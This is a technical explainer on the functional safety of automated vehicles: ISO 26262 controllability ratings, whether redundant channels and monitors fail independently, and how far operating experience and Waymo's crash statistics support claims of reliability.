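Transferability is the vehicle's ability to switch to a fallback and reach a safe condition before the fault causes harm. T0 means a seamless switch to a fully redundant system, and T1 means a reliable but limited fallback, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder. At T2, the fallback works only in some conditions, or the vehicle may have to stop in the lane. At T3, there is no usable fallback. Engineers inject faults and record how quickly the vehicle detects them, where it stops and how often it succeeds. They base the class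 on the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate.

The class can be worse on the road than in the design. A truck designed to pull onto the shoulder is classed as T1, but where the shoulder is blocked it can only stop in its lane, which is T2. Shinde and colleagues propose that engineers qualify the T1 claim, collect more evidence or keep the truck off such roads.

Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do. It runs from P0 to P3 and takes the worst result from four measurements:

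- how closely the vehicle's motion matches what people expect in that situation
- how clearly its motion reveals its next manoeuvre
- whether its indicators and brake lights agree with its motion
- how often it brakes or swerves without a visible reason

Timing matters for the second measurement. If a pedestrian has four seconds to decide whether to cross and needs 1.5 seconds to respond, the vehicle's planned movement must be clear within 2.5 seconds.

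The two ratings combine into a controllability class:

| | P0 or P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | C0 | C1 | C2 |
| T1 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
| T2 | C2 | C3 | C3 |
| T3 | C3 | C3 | C3 |

Shinde and colleagues present this rule only as an illustration, and they also mention a simpler one that takes the worse of the two ratings. The choice between them can determine whether a potentially fatal failure needs an ASIL. With T0 and P1, their own rule gives C0, which means QM for any hazard, while the simpler rule gives C1, which means ASIL B for a hazard with S3 and E4.

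### Whether the proposal lowers the level without lowering the risk

Suppose a driverless truck has a failure rated S3, E4 and C3, so preventing it requires ASIL D. Its makers then show that the fallback deserves T1 and that the truck behaves predictably. The controllability class becomes C1, which lowers the requirement to ASIL B even though the truck and its accident rate haven't changed.

A lower rating is reasonable if the fallback prevents the harm, as it is when a driver does. But unlike a driver, the fallback is part of the product, an electronic system that can fail. ASIL decomposition could assign ASIL D to a conventional fallback and QM to the main driving system, so one of them would still have to meet the full level. Shinde and colleagues require evidence of the fallback's speed and success rate, but they don't assign it an ASIL. If engineers used the ASIL B rating for the whole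 function, neither system would need ASIL D.

As a safeguard, the paper normally bars engineers from crediting a fallback both when deriving the ASIL and as a measure that meets it. But crediting it once is enough to lower the ASIL from D to B. The paper also states that the new class only supplements the normal rating and doesn't relax any ASIL. Yet it proposes that engineers enter the class in the controllability column of the ASIL table, and notes that a low class goes with a lower ASIL. Using the class can therefore lower the level from D, where it would otherwise stay, even though the risk does not fall.

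The required success rate can also be very hard to demonstrate. If the main system needs the fallback once in 1,000 hours, and the truck is allowed at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, the fallback can fail at most once in 100,000 uses. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 fault injections without a failure. Shinde and colleagues accept that a limited number of trials can't support claims of very high success rates.

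Controllability concerns what people can do after a malfunction, but most of the evidence for predictability would come from normal driving. A truck that always signals clearly may still swerve without warning when its steering fails. The rule limits this problem because predictability can worsen the class set by the fallback but cannot improve it. Predictability would therefore be more useful as a separate requirement for normal driving than as part of controllability.

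### Keeping the ratings or dropping them

The ratings still separate serious hazards from minor ones when every failure is rated C3. Across the 12 remaining combinations of severity and exposure, three give QM, three ASIL A, three ASIL B, two ASIL C and one ASIL D. Suppliers of motors, brakes and computers also need a level to design to, often before anyone knows which vehicle will use the part, and C3 is a simple and cautious default for these parts.

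Experts seem to apply the ratings fairly consistently to conventional cars. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 hazard assessments from car industry projects, all concerning unintended acceleration or similar faults. Two engineers reviewed each one and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior colleague settled the rest. The engineers had trained together and were checking existing assessments, so teams writing new ones would probably agree less often. When nine language models rated the same kinds of hazards, the best score for controllability was lower than the best scores for severity and exposure.

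The main reason to drop the ratings is that hazards in the same class can differ greatly in risk. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards without a malfunction, already does not use ASILs. Engineers check only whether severity and controllability are rated zero, and leave exposure out of the initial evaluation. Putze and colleagues call this a possible step backwards and ask for a justification. A controllability rating of zero means only "controllable in general", so some harm may remain even when engineers can set the hazard aside under the standard.

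An informative annex to ISO 21448 offers a better replacement, in which engineers use probabilities instead of classes:

permitted failure rate = acceptable rate of harm ÷ (probability of a dangerous situation × probability that nobody prevents the harm × probability of serious injury)

Suppose that one serious injury in 100 million hours is acceptable, that one failure in ten happens in a dangerous situation, and that one in ten of the resulting crashes causes a serious injury. If a driver corrects 99 out of 100 dangerous failures, the system may fail once in 10,000 hours. With nobody to correct them, it may fail only once in a million hours. That is 100 times stricter, whereas going from ASIL B to ASIL D tightens the limit on random hardware failures only tenfold.

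Putze and colleagues point out that this formula covers only one path to harm, so engineers have to add up the results for all the paths. The probabilities also depend on the system, and each needs its own evidence. A quantitative risk norm also needs such data. The work seems worthwhile for perception and planning, because the car's behaviour affects every factor in the formula. Engineers know how a steering motor can fail, so an ASIL with C3 is probably good enough there.

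### What would settle it

Several teams could independently rate the same driverless functions. If one team assigned ASIL B and another ASIL D to the same failure, the standard would need clearer rules before anyone could rely on its ratings. The teams should record their severity, exposure and controllability ratings as well as the ASIL, since two errors can cancel out and give the same ASIL.

Fleet operators could check exposure ratings against their driving logs. Before launch, they would write down the share of time they expect vehicles to spend in each situation. They would then compare it with the recorded share, and repeat the comparison after major changes to the software or routes. If exposure often changed by a class or more, a rating assigned once during design would be inadequate.

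Measuring controllability requires experiments with real or simulated failures. Researchers could inject the same steering fault into a car with an attentive driver, a car with a distracted driver, and a driverless car with a fallback, then count how often each avoids a crash. About 300 trials without a crash would support a success rate of 99% under the conditions tested. If vehicles rated C1 under the Torc proposal crashed as often as those rated C3, the new class would not justify a lower ASIL. Even if they crashed far less often, engineers would still have to show that the fallback is ready whenever the main system fails.

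## Do redundant channels and monitors fail independently?

A fallback helps only if it works when the main system fails, and a single cause can make both fail. Suppose either of two channels can keep a system safe, and each fails once in 10,000 demands. If the channels fail independently, both fail once in 100 million demands. If one in ten of each channel's failures is shared with the other, both fail once in 100,000 demands, a thousand times as often. Making each channel ten times as reliable also cuts joint failures only tenfold if the channels still share one failure in ten, compared with a hundredfold if they are independent.

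*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for separate channels in automated cars, using the example of a car with two sensing subsystems that can each support safe driving alone. If each subsystem fails with probability p and the failures are independent, both fail with probability p². Separate hardware helps when mud covers a camera lens, because the radar is unaffected, but not when the scene itself is hard for both subsystems.

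Hard demands cause joint failures even when neither channel affects the other. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on 1% of those and never on the rest. Each channel then fails once in 10,000 demands overall, but both fail together once in a million, 100 times as often as the simple product suggests. The general formula, which Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, take from earlier work, is

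probability that both fail = p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub> + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

where p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> are the average failure probabilities, and θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub> are the probabilities of failure on a particular demand. The covariance is positive when the channels tend to find the same demands hard.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and a voter accepts the majority answer. Its supporters expected separately written programs to fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from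 the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed on each of two inputs. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from Irvine failed on all of those inputs. If these two programs had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

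About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding errors then gave wrong answers in borderline cases. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry rather than the specification.

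The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Redundancy can still be useful. Burns and Littlewood's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* points out that a majority vote among three of these programs was, on average, considerably more reliable than a single program, but engineers can't calculate the benefit by multiplying failure rates. This matters again because, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made extra versions cheap to produce and people are experimenting with them. Versions from the same model may well share even more mistakes than the students' versions did.

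### Why experiments cannot confirm independence at very low rates

Knight and Leveson could reject independence because their programs failed often enough to produce many coincident failures. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers three programs that run once a second and each fail once in a million runs. The system fails if at least two of them fail in the same run. The chance of a system failure in any hour is about one in 100 million if the programs fail independently, but could be as high as about one in 100 if they don't.

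In another of their examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours. Independent programs would produce about three coincident failures in ten billion hours. If the true rate were one in ten million hours, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing no coincident failures. Testers who took that result as proof of independence would underestimate the rate by a factor of more than 300.

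Testers would have to run the programs together for as long as they would test a single system against the same limit to rule out the higher rate. Redundancy therefore saves no testing unless engineers can justify independence some other way. Butler and Finelli see little hope of a general model of joint failures, because checking it at such low rates would require even more testing.

### Errors that networks and sensors share

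Separate training does not make neural networks independent either. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained classifiers on standard sets of small images and varied the training data, architecture and starting weights. Even between the most different networks, the correlation between errors was close to 0.60. For two networks with the same error probability p and a correlation of ρ,

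probability that both are wrong = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If each network failed once in 10,000 images and the correlation were still 0.6, they would fail together about once in 17,000 images. The second network would prevent only about 40% of the first network's failures. The correlation might be different at such low rates, but nobody can assume it disappears.

Correlation between the networks' errors also removes the saving in test data. In the most favourable case Gottschalk and colleagues consider, testing two independent networks separately would take about 28,700 times less data than testing them together. With a correlation of 0.6, separate tests would take about one and a half times as much data as testing them together. Training networks to make uncorrelated errors succeeded, but it made each network less accurate. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit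 worked better, though the errors still weren't independent.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured the overlap for road scenes by running seven object detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator and counting both missed objects and false detections. The table compares three pairs. Its last column gives a rough upper limit on what the overlap would have been if the same number of errors had been independent.

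| Pair of detectors | At least one is wrong | Both are wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n (same family) | 25.0% | 15.6% | 4.1% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 27.5% | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| FCOS and SSD | 32.2% | 7.1% | 3.9% |

Detectors from the same family share the most errors, but even FCOS and SSD, which had the smallest overlap of all 21 pairs, shared almost twice as many as they would have if their errors were independent. Five different detectors were all wrong in 4.4% of cases, which no voting rule can correct. If each had been wrong independently in a fifth of cases, the figure would have been about 0.03%. When one detector was used with five cameras placed up to 60 centimetres from the centre, it was wrong in every view in 9.7% of cases. Some of the objects involved may have been too far away to matter to the car.

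Different kinds of sensor should share fewer errors than different networks using the same camera. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats independence as a reasonable assumption in simple cases, such as direct sunlight that blinds a camera but not a radar. But a software fault can freeze or delay sensor data before the car combines it. Bad weather can also combine with a worn or misaligned sensor to produce errors that the car may accept as real because they look like ordinary clutter.

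Measurements of how often cameras, radars and lidars miss the same object seem to be much scarcer than those for networks. Even a small overlap would make a vote among them much less reliable. In the earlier example of a two-out-of-three vote among a camera, a lidar and a radar, the vote would miss one pedestrian in 90,000 if the sensors failed independently. If heavy snow or a shared fault made two of the sensors both miss one pedestrian in 10,000, the vote would miss about one in 9,000.

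### Obstacle detection for driverless freight trains

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, use redundancy to meet a SIL 3 target with cameras that have high error rates. Their system would detect obstacles on the track for driverless freight trains running at up to 120 km/h. The hazard is a report that the track is clear when it isn't. They allow this once in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour), because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

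The design has three modules with two channels each. One channel in each module uses conventional image processing, and the other uses a neural network. They have separate cameras, processor boards and power supplies. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and the train brakes as soon as the three modules disagree. An obstacle therefore goes unnoticed only if all six channels miss it.

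To look for types of obstacle that a network always misses, Gleirscher and colleagues adapt the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many coupons a collector must draw at random to get every type. They first divide the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes, using the mathematical structure of the network. Testers then draw obstacle images from a large database until every class has appeared. With ten equally common classes, this takes about 29 images on average. In general,

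expected number of images = ∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x)) × … × (1 − e^(−pₗx))] dx

where p₁ to pₗ are the probabilities of the l classes. The testers next suppose that the network overlooks one further type of obstacle, with a small probability of its own, and calculate how many more draws would almost certainly include it. If it never appears, they conclude that the list of classes is complete.

Gleirscher and colleagues prefer this method to simple sampling, which needs too many images to show a very low error rate. But the method loses most of this advantage for rare obstacles. A type that makes up one obstacle in 10,000 has a 5% chance of never appearing in 30,000 random draws, the same number the ordinary calculation requires. The database must also contain each type about as often as trains meet it.

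A separate test is meant to show that the two channels in a module are independent. For each image, an algorithm finds the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer. A chi-square test then checks whether the two sets of pixels are associated. If it finds an association, developers retrain or redesign the network. If it doesn't, Gleirscher and colleagues treat the two channels' missed obstacles as independent.

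Two channels that rely on different parts of an image could still both miss a dark object at dusk, so a difference in the pixels they use does not show that they fail independently. Channels that rely on the same pixels when they correctly detect an obstacle could also miss different obstacles. A chi-square test that finds no relationship may have used too few images to detect one.

The calculation assumes that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, so a module misses 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.0016. A train meets an obstacle or degraded images twice a day. The hazard rate is then

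2 ÷ 24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

which is almost 300 times better than the target. For a single module, the paper prints a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but its own figures give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴.

Meeting the target depends far more on independence than on the assumed 4% miss rate. Even if every channel missed 10% of obstacles, the product would be 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, still within the target. The table shows the effect of losing independence when each channel misses 4%.

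| Assumption | An obstacle goes unnoticed about once in |
|---|---|
| All six channels are independent | 3 billion hours |
| All six share one in 1,000 of a channel's misses | 300,000 hours |
| Channels within a module are independent, but the three modules always fail together | 7,500 hours |
| SIL 3 target | 10 million hours |

To meet the target, all six channels may miss the same obstacle only about once in 830,000. All six use cameras, so fog or snow could affect them all. Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect that such images are unusable and stop the train. That seems likely in thick fog, but less likely in light mist, where the images still look usable. They also assume that the ordinary software, developed to SIL 4, has no remaining dangerous faults.

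The rail standard EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore use ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which lets the analysis include errors left over from training.

### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid having to measure joint failures by making one channel so simple that it may have no dangerous faults at all. They developed the idea from the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where a simple hard-wired system backs up a program of about 100,000 lines. Suppose channel A is complex and fails on a given demand with probability p<sub>A</sub>. Channel B is simple, and p<sub>B</sub> is the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. The argument has four steps:

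1. If B is perfect, the system never fails, because B handles every demand.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst case, in which it fails whenever A does.
3. B either has a fault or doesn't, whatever the next demand is. If p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> are known, a failure of A on that demand therefore doesn't change the probability that B has one.
4. The probability that the system fails is therefore at most p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>.

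Demands that are hard for both channels no longer need a separate term, because the second step already assumes that B, if imperfect, fails on every demand that is hard for A.

The probabilities still have to come from an assessor, whose doubts about the two channels may be connected. If A fails in testing, for example, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both. Littlewood and Rushby cover this with an allowance, C, for causes common to both channels:

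probability of system failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × P<sub>A</sub> × P<sub>B</sub>

where P<sub>A</sub> and P<sub>B</sub> are the assessor's estimates. With C at 0.00001, P<sub>A</sub> at 0.001 and P<sub>B</sub> at 0.01, the limit is about 0.00002, which is in the SIL 4 band for functions on demand. Reducing both estimates to 0.0001 would only halve the limit, because C would then account for nearly all of it. British nuclear assessors do not accept claims below 0.00001 for common causes.

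An assessor also needs evidence for P<sub>B</sub>, such as a formal proof and a clean test record. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes adding the operating records of similar earlier systems. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel, but the connections between the assessor's doubts remain a difficulty.

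### When the argument works for a learned component

For a monitor that checks a continuously running system, Littlewood and Rushby use failure rates:

dangerous failures per hour ≤ M + F × P<sub>B</sub>

Here F is the rate of dangerous outputs from the main system, P<sub>B</sub> is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures caused by parts the two share, such as sensors. The main system can be a neural network because nobody needs to know why it fails.

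The steering limiter described earlier is a good candidate because it only compares a command with a fixed maximum. Suppose the network gives an extreme command once in 100 hours, and an assessor puts the chance that the limiter is imperfect at one in 1,000. If we ignore any parts they share, the upper bound is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, which only just reaches SIL 1. A bound of one in 100 million hours would require a one in a million chance of imperfection, while Littlewood and Rushby consider values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible. The bound is pessimistic, since even a faulty limiter would probably stop most extreme commands.

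The argument also suits timing. Burns and Littlewood apply it to a complex channel that sometimes misses deadlines, backed up by a simple one that developers can analyse completely. A network with a variable response time could have this kind of backup.

The argument does not cover a monitor that has to recognise pedestrians. Its code may be free of faults, but its check may match the real world in one scene and not in the next. Littlewood and Rushby say that such a match can be more or less reliable, but not perfect. Using two perception channels therefore brings back the covariance and the need to measure joint failures.

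A monitor that works as designed can still be dangerous if it checks the wrong thing. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset. The aircraft had stalled and was in fact rolling that fast. The reset blanked the main instruments while the pilots were trying to recover.

A simple monitor may also leave some dangerous errors unchecked. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) notes that a monitor simpler than the main perception system can detect only some of that system's errors. If the network makes a dangerous error once in 100 hours and the monitor checks for 90% of such errors, one still gets through every 1,000 hours, even if the monitor catches every error it checks for.

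### Checking independence in a particular design

Engineers can begin by running the finished channels on the same inputs and counting joint failures, which is a much more direct check than comparing pixels. The test needs relatively few inputs when the individual error rates are high. For two train channels that each miss 4% of obstacles, 10,000 independent obstacle images should produce about 16 joint misses if the channels fail independently. A correlation of 0.6 between their misses would produce about 246.

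They should also count the joint misses separately for night, fog, low sun and other conditions, because channels that seem independent in daylight may fail together in fog.

Even if each pair of channels fails independently, that does not show that all six almost never fail together. To show with 95% confidence that this happens less than once in 830,000 obstacles, testers would need about 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss. One train meeting two obstacles a day would take more than 3,000 years to encounter that many, so testers would need a large fleet or a convincing simulation.

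Engineers can look for shared causes of failure much sooner by creating them on purpose. They can dirty several lenses, freeze the data stream, cut a power supply or move a sensor out of position, and record which channels still work. These tests can reveal connections between channels that nobody had noticed, but engineers need operating data to estimate how often each cause occurs.

For a simple monitor, engineers would instead prove that its check works, list every sensor and circuit it shares with the network, and replay the network's dangerous outputs to see how many the monitor stops.

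Independence is much easier to disprove than to confirm. If two channels each fail once in 10,000 demands, a joint failure within the first million demands would be strong evidence against independence, because independent channels would have only a 1% chance of failing together that soon.

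## How much credit can operating experience earn?

A proven-in-use argument relies on a component's operating record in place of evidence about how it was developed. IEC 61508 calls this route 2S and ordinary compliance with the standard route 1S. ISO 26262 has a similar route for cars, which Schildbach describes as an exceptional way to bypass the standard's development process. To qualify, the component must have been used in other vehicles or safety-related industries, have passed field tests, or be an off-the-shelf product.

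### The hours each standard requires

Analog Devices explains that both standards use the same formula:

required hours = (1 ÷ r) × χ²(c, 2f + 2) ÷ 2

Here r is the failure rate to be shown, c is the confidence level, f is the number of failures in the record, and χ² is the chi-squared value for 2f + 2 degrees of freedom. With 95% confidence and no failures, the formula reduces to the 3/r rule. The table applies it to the strict edge of each SIL band, as IEC 61508 does, and to the incident limits that Schildbach gives for the two highest ASILs.

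| Level | Rate to be shown | Confidence | Hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | One in a million hours | 95% | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | One in 10 million hours | 95% | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | One in 100 million hours | 95% | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | One in a billion hours | 95% | 3 billion |
| ASIL C | One in 100 million hours | 70% | 120 million |
| ASIL D | One in a billion hours | 70% | 1.2 billion |

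One failure in the record roughly doubles the hours needed for each ASIL. Schildbach's limits for ASIL B and ASIL A are one failure per ten million hours and one per million hours, which would require 12 million and 1.2 million failure-free hours. Both limits need checking against ISO 26262, because the standard gives B and C the same limit for random hardware failures and may do so here too.

The ASIL C and D limits are ten times stricter than the corresponding limits for random hardware failures, but car engineers apply them to random and systematic failures combined, whereas IEC 61508 uses operating hours to show that systematic failures are rare enough.

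The rail standard EN 50129 recommends far less. According to *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015), it suggests one million operating hours and at least two years' experience with different equipment for SIL 3 and SIL 4, along with a safety analysis and a record of changes, even minor ones. By the 3/r rule, a million hours without a failure supports a failure rate of three per million hours, which is only SIL 1, so the safety analysis has to support the rest of a SIL 3 or SIL 4 claim.

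Both main standards are changing. According to IEC (2026), the third edition has new wording, explanations and examples for Annex D of Part 7, which covers proven in use. Part 8 of ISO 26262, which contains the car version (ISO, 2018), is also due for revision.

### The conditions behind the hours

Software failures are systematic, so it may seem odd to give software a failure rate at all. Schäbe and Braband justify the rate with a limit theorem. If a program contains many faults, each rarely triggered and independent of the others, and its surroundings trigger them at random, then the failures together approach a Poisson process, in which they arrive at a constant average rate. The theorem needs three things from the record:

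- The component and its surroundings stay the same. If developers fix a bug, the result usually counts as a different component.
- Somebody can observe every failure, and records it.
- Operators record every hour of use, including when a unit is out of service.

Two accidents illustrate the first condition. The software that measured the Ariane 4 rocket's motion worked on every flight, and because of that record, engineers reused it in Ariane 5 with less testing. But Ariane 5 accelerated faster sideways, and on its first flight in 1996, a number became too large for the software to convert. Both the main and backup computers shut down.

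The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband estimate that the machines had run for about 50,000 hours before the first accident, far too few to support even a SIL 1 claim. One fault occurred only when an operator typed an unusual series of keystrokes within eight seconds, which took some practice, so the inputs changed as operators became more skilled. Schäbe and Braband also think developers probably modified the software after the accidents began, which would have restarted the count of hours.

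Even very small differences in use can limit how well operating experience applies to a new customer. Ladkin describes critical programs with a maintenance mode, in which the program stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. A supplier's operating records usually leave this mode out. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the program will fail, even if every other input matches the record.

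### An operating system with 100 million hours

In Ladkin's main example, a company wants to run a SIL 3 function on a real-time operating system. The company has detailed logs of about 100 million hours in which the function never failed. That is more than three times the 30 million hours needed at the least strict end of SIL 3, but only a third of the hours needed at the strictest end.

Ladkin first objects that the hours are not interchangeable. In a Poisson process, the chance of failing in the next moment is the same however long the system has been running. But an operating system is very unlikely to fail just after start-up, while one that has gradually filled its memory may be seconds from a crash. A thousand computers that each run for an hour may therefore never reach the state that makes one computer fail after 1,000 hours.

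The company could instead treat everything from start-up to shutdown as one trial. The input to each trial is then every signal the system received, along with its timing. No such input is likely to occur twice, and Ladkin doesn't see how anyone could show that future use will have the same distribution of inputs. Even a restart may not make the trials independent. According to a colleague of his, the Linux kernel deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to help generate random numbers.

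Ladkin goes too far when he requires exactly the same inputs to occur again. Two samples can come from the same distribution without sharing any members, just as two opinion polls can interview different people. Schäbe and Braband ask only that the conditions hold approximately and are plausible. But somebody still has to show that the old and new inputs come from similar distributions, and a count of hours is no evidence of that. Ladkin accepts the calculation for protection systems that reset after each demand, but he found it strange that Annex D of the 2010 edition recommends the method particularly for operating systems.

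A driverless car is much more like the operating system because it runs for hours at a time, keeps track of what its sensors have detected, and almost never encounters the same scene twice.

### Retraining and the clock

Developers also break the first condition every time they retrain a network used in a fleet of cars. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives new software every six weeks, each version accumulates 24 million miles, or about a million hours at 25 miles per hour. Even without one dangerous failure, that would support only SIL 1 before the next version restarts the count.

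Waymo avoids this limit in its public safety data by combining all its software versions, because splitting the miles by version would make the results less certain. Researchers have long done the same for automatic emergency braking, sometimes combining data from several manufacturers. Combining versions is reasonable for estimating how many crashes the technology has prevented so far, but the combined rate is a poor measure of the newest version's safety. In a record of 271 million miles, a version that drove 24 million miles with twice the crash rate of the other versions would raise the combined rate by only about 9%.

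Some operating evidence could still count after an update, such as the hours a conventional steering limiter has run, if developers retrain the network without changing the limiter. But the limiter's inputs come from the network, and the retrained network may send it commands that the old one never did. Engineers would have to compare the two sets of commands before counting the old hours.

Bayesian methods offer partial credit instead of all or nothing. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply conservative Bayesian inference to a car that has driven safely in one season and is about to drive in another. The car, its software and the city stay the same. The assessor wants to claim that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000, and starts with these beliefs:

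- In each season, there is an 80% chance that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000.
- There is a 90% chance that summer is no more dangerous for the car than winter. Weather and traffic data support this belief, since 9% of summer scenarios are difficult, compared with 14% in winter.

With these beliefs, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide about as much evidence as 120 in summer. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence because it can't remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse.

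Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Earlier research, including work by Zhao and colleagues, had already applied the same kind of reasoning to new versions of a car. Justifying the belief that a retrained network is no worse than the old one is a bigger obstacle than the mathematics. Weather records can support a claim about summer, but no comparable records exist for a new set of parameters. Developers can run both networks on stored images, yet a network can improve on average while getting worse at something rare. To rule that out for failures that occur once in 10,000 encounters, they would need about 30,000 suitable encounters, and with that many they could assess the new network directly.

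### Failures that leave no record

Most public data on driverless cars consist of crash reports. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian who then jumps clear, there is no crash and usually no report. The same happens during supervised testing when the human brakes in time. If one dangerous failure in 100 ended in a reported crash, a record with no crashes in 10 million hours could be consistent with about 30 dangerous failures per million hours, several times what SIL 1 allows.

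Operators have much better data of their own. Salako and Muhammad describe how a company could log the decisions of the monitor they studied, which either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. Each entry records the software version, the monitor's inputs and the driving conditions, and analysts later work out what the monitor should have done. In their illustration, 50,000 decisions at one junction type, in dry daylight and within a narrow speed range, include two needless interventions and two missed ones, all four of which might be absent from a crash database.

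Such a log can still be wrong. To judge an intervention, analysts need a model of how other road users would have behaved without it, and Salako and Muhammad do not account for mistakes in the analysts' labels. An event that every sensor missed may not appear in the log.

### What driverless fleets have recorded

Waymo has published by far the most operating data. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The methods come from peer-reviewed papers by its own researchers, the latest of which covered 56.7 million miles.

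*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's driverless crashes with police records for human drivers in the same areas. It is an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation funded by insurers. The researchers first read the reports of 736 crashes involving highly automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, leaving aside the expensive sensors and the company name on the door.

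| | Waymo's own data | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 81% lower |

The two analyses agree closely on the overall difference, although they count crashes differently for both Waymo's cars and human drivers. Waymo includes every crash with an alleged injury. For human drivers, it adds an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues make neither adjustment. These choices have a large effect in San Francisco, where Waymo calculates a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues calculate 1.27. Waymo's cars look safer with either figure, but the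 size of the difference depends heavily on the benchmark.

Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. Nobody was inside the Waymo car in about half of the driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged worth reporting, so there were fewer people to hurt. This can't explain most of the difference, because crashes in which an airbag inflated were also 82% less common in Waymo's data, and airbags inflate whether or not anybody is in the car.

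Much less is known about other fleets. Teoh and colleagues found that other companies publish little or no mileage, and no national rule requires it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) therefore compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. Of the 736 crashes in the paper, 141 involved Cruise, a robotaxi company that stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody can say whether its crash rate was high.

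An industry association put the total for all American operators at 145 million miles by May 2025. Extrapolating from this and from Waymo's figures, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates about 300 million by the end of that year. It also finds that reported incidents fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. Some of that fall may be because in June 2025 American regulators stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents.

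### What the mileage supports

At an assumed average of 25 miles per hour, Waymo's 271.3 million miles amount to about 10.9 million hours. The table expresses Waymo's crash counts, calculated from the published percentages, per hour of driving. The third column gives the highest rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence. Waymo doesn't publish fatal crashes separately but counts them among the three crashes with a serious injury or worse, so the last two rows show the lowest and highest possible numbers of fatal crashes.

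| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate is at most one in | Human rate is about one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 52,000 hours | 11,000 hours |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 1.4 million hours | 190,000 hours |
| Death, if none of the three was fatal | 0 | 3.6 million hours | 1.8 million hours |
| Death, if all three were fatal | 3 | 1.4 million hours | 1.8 million hours |

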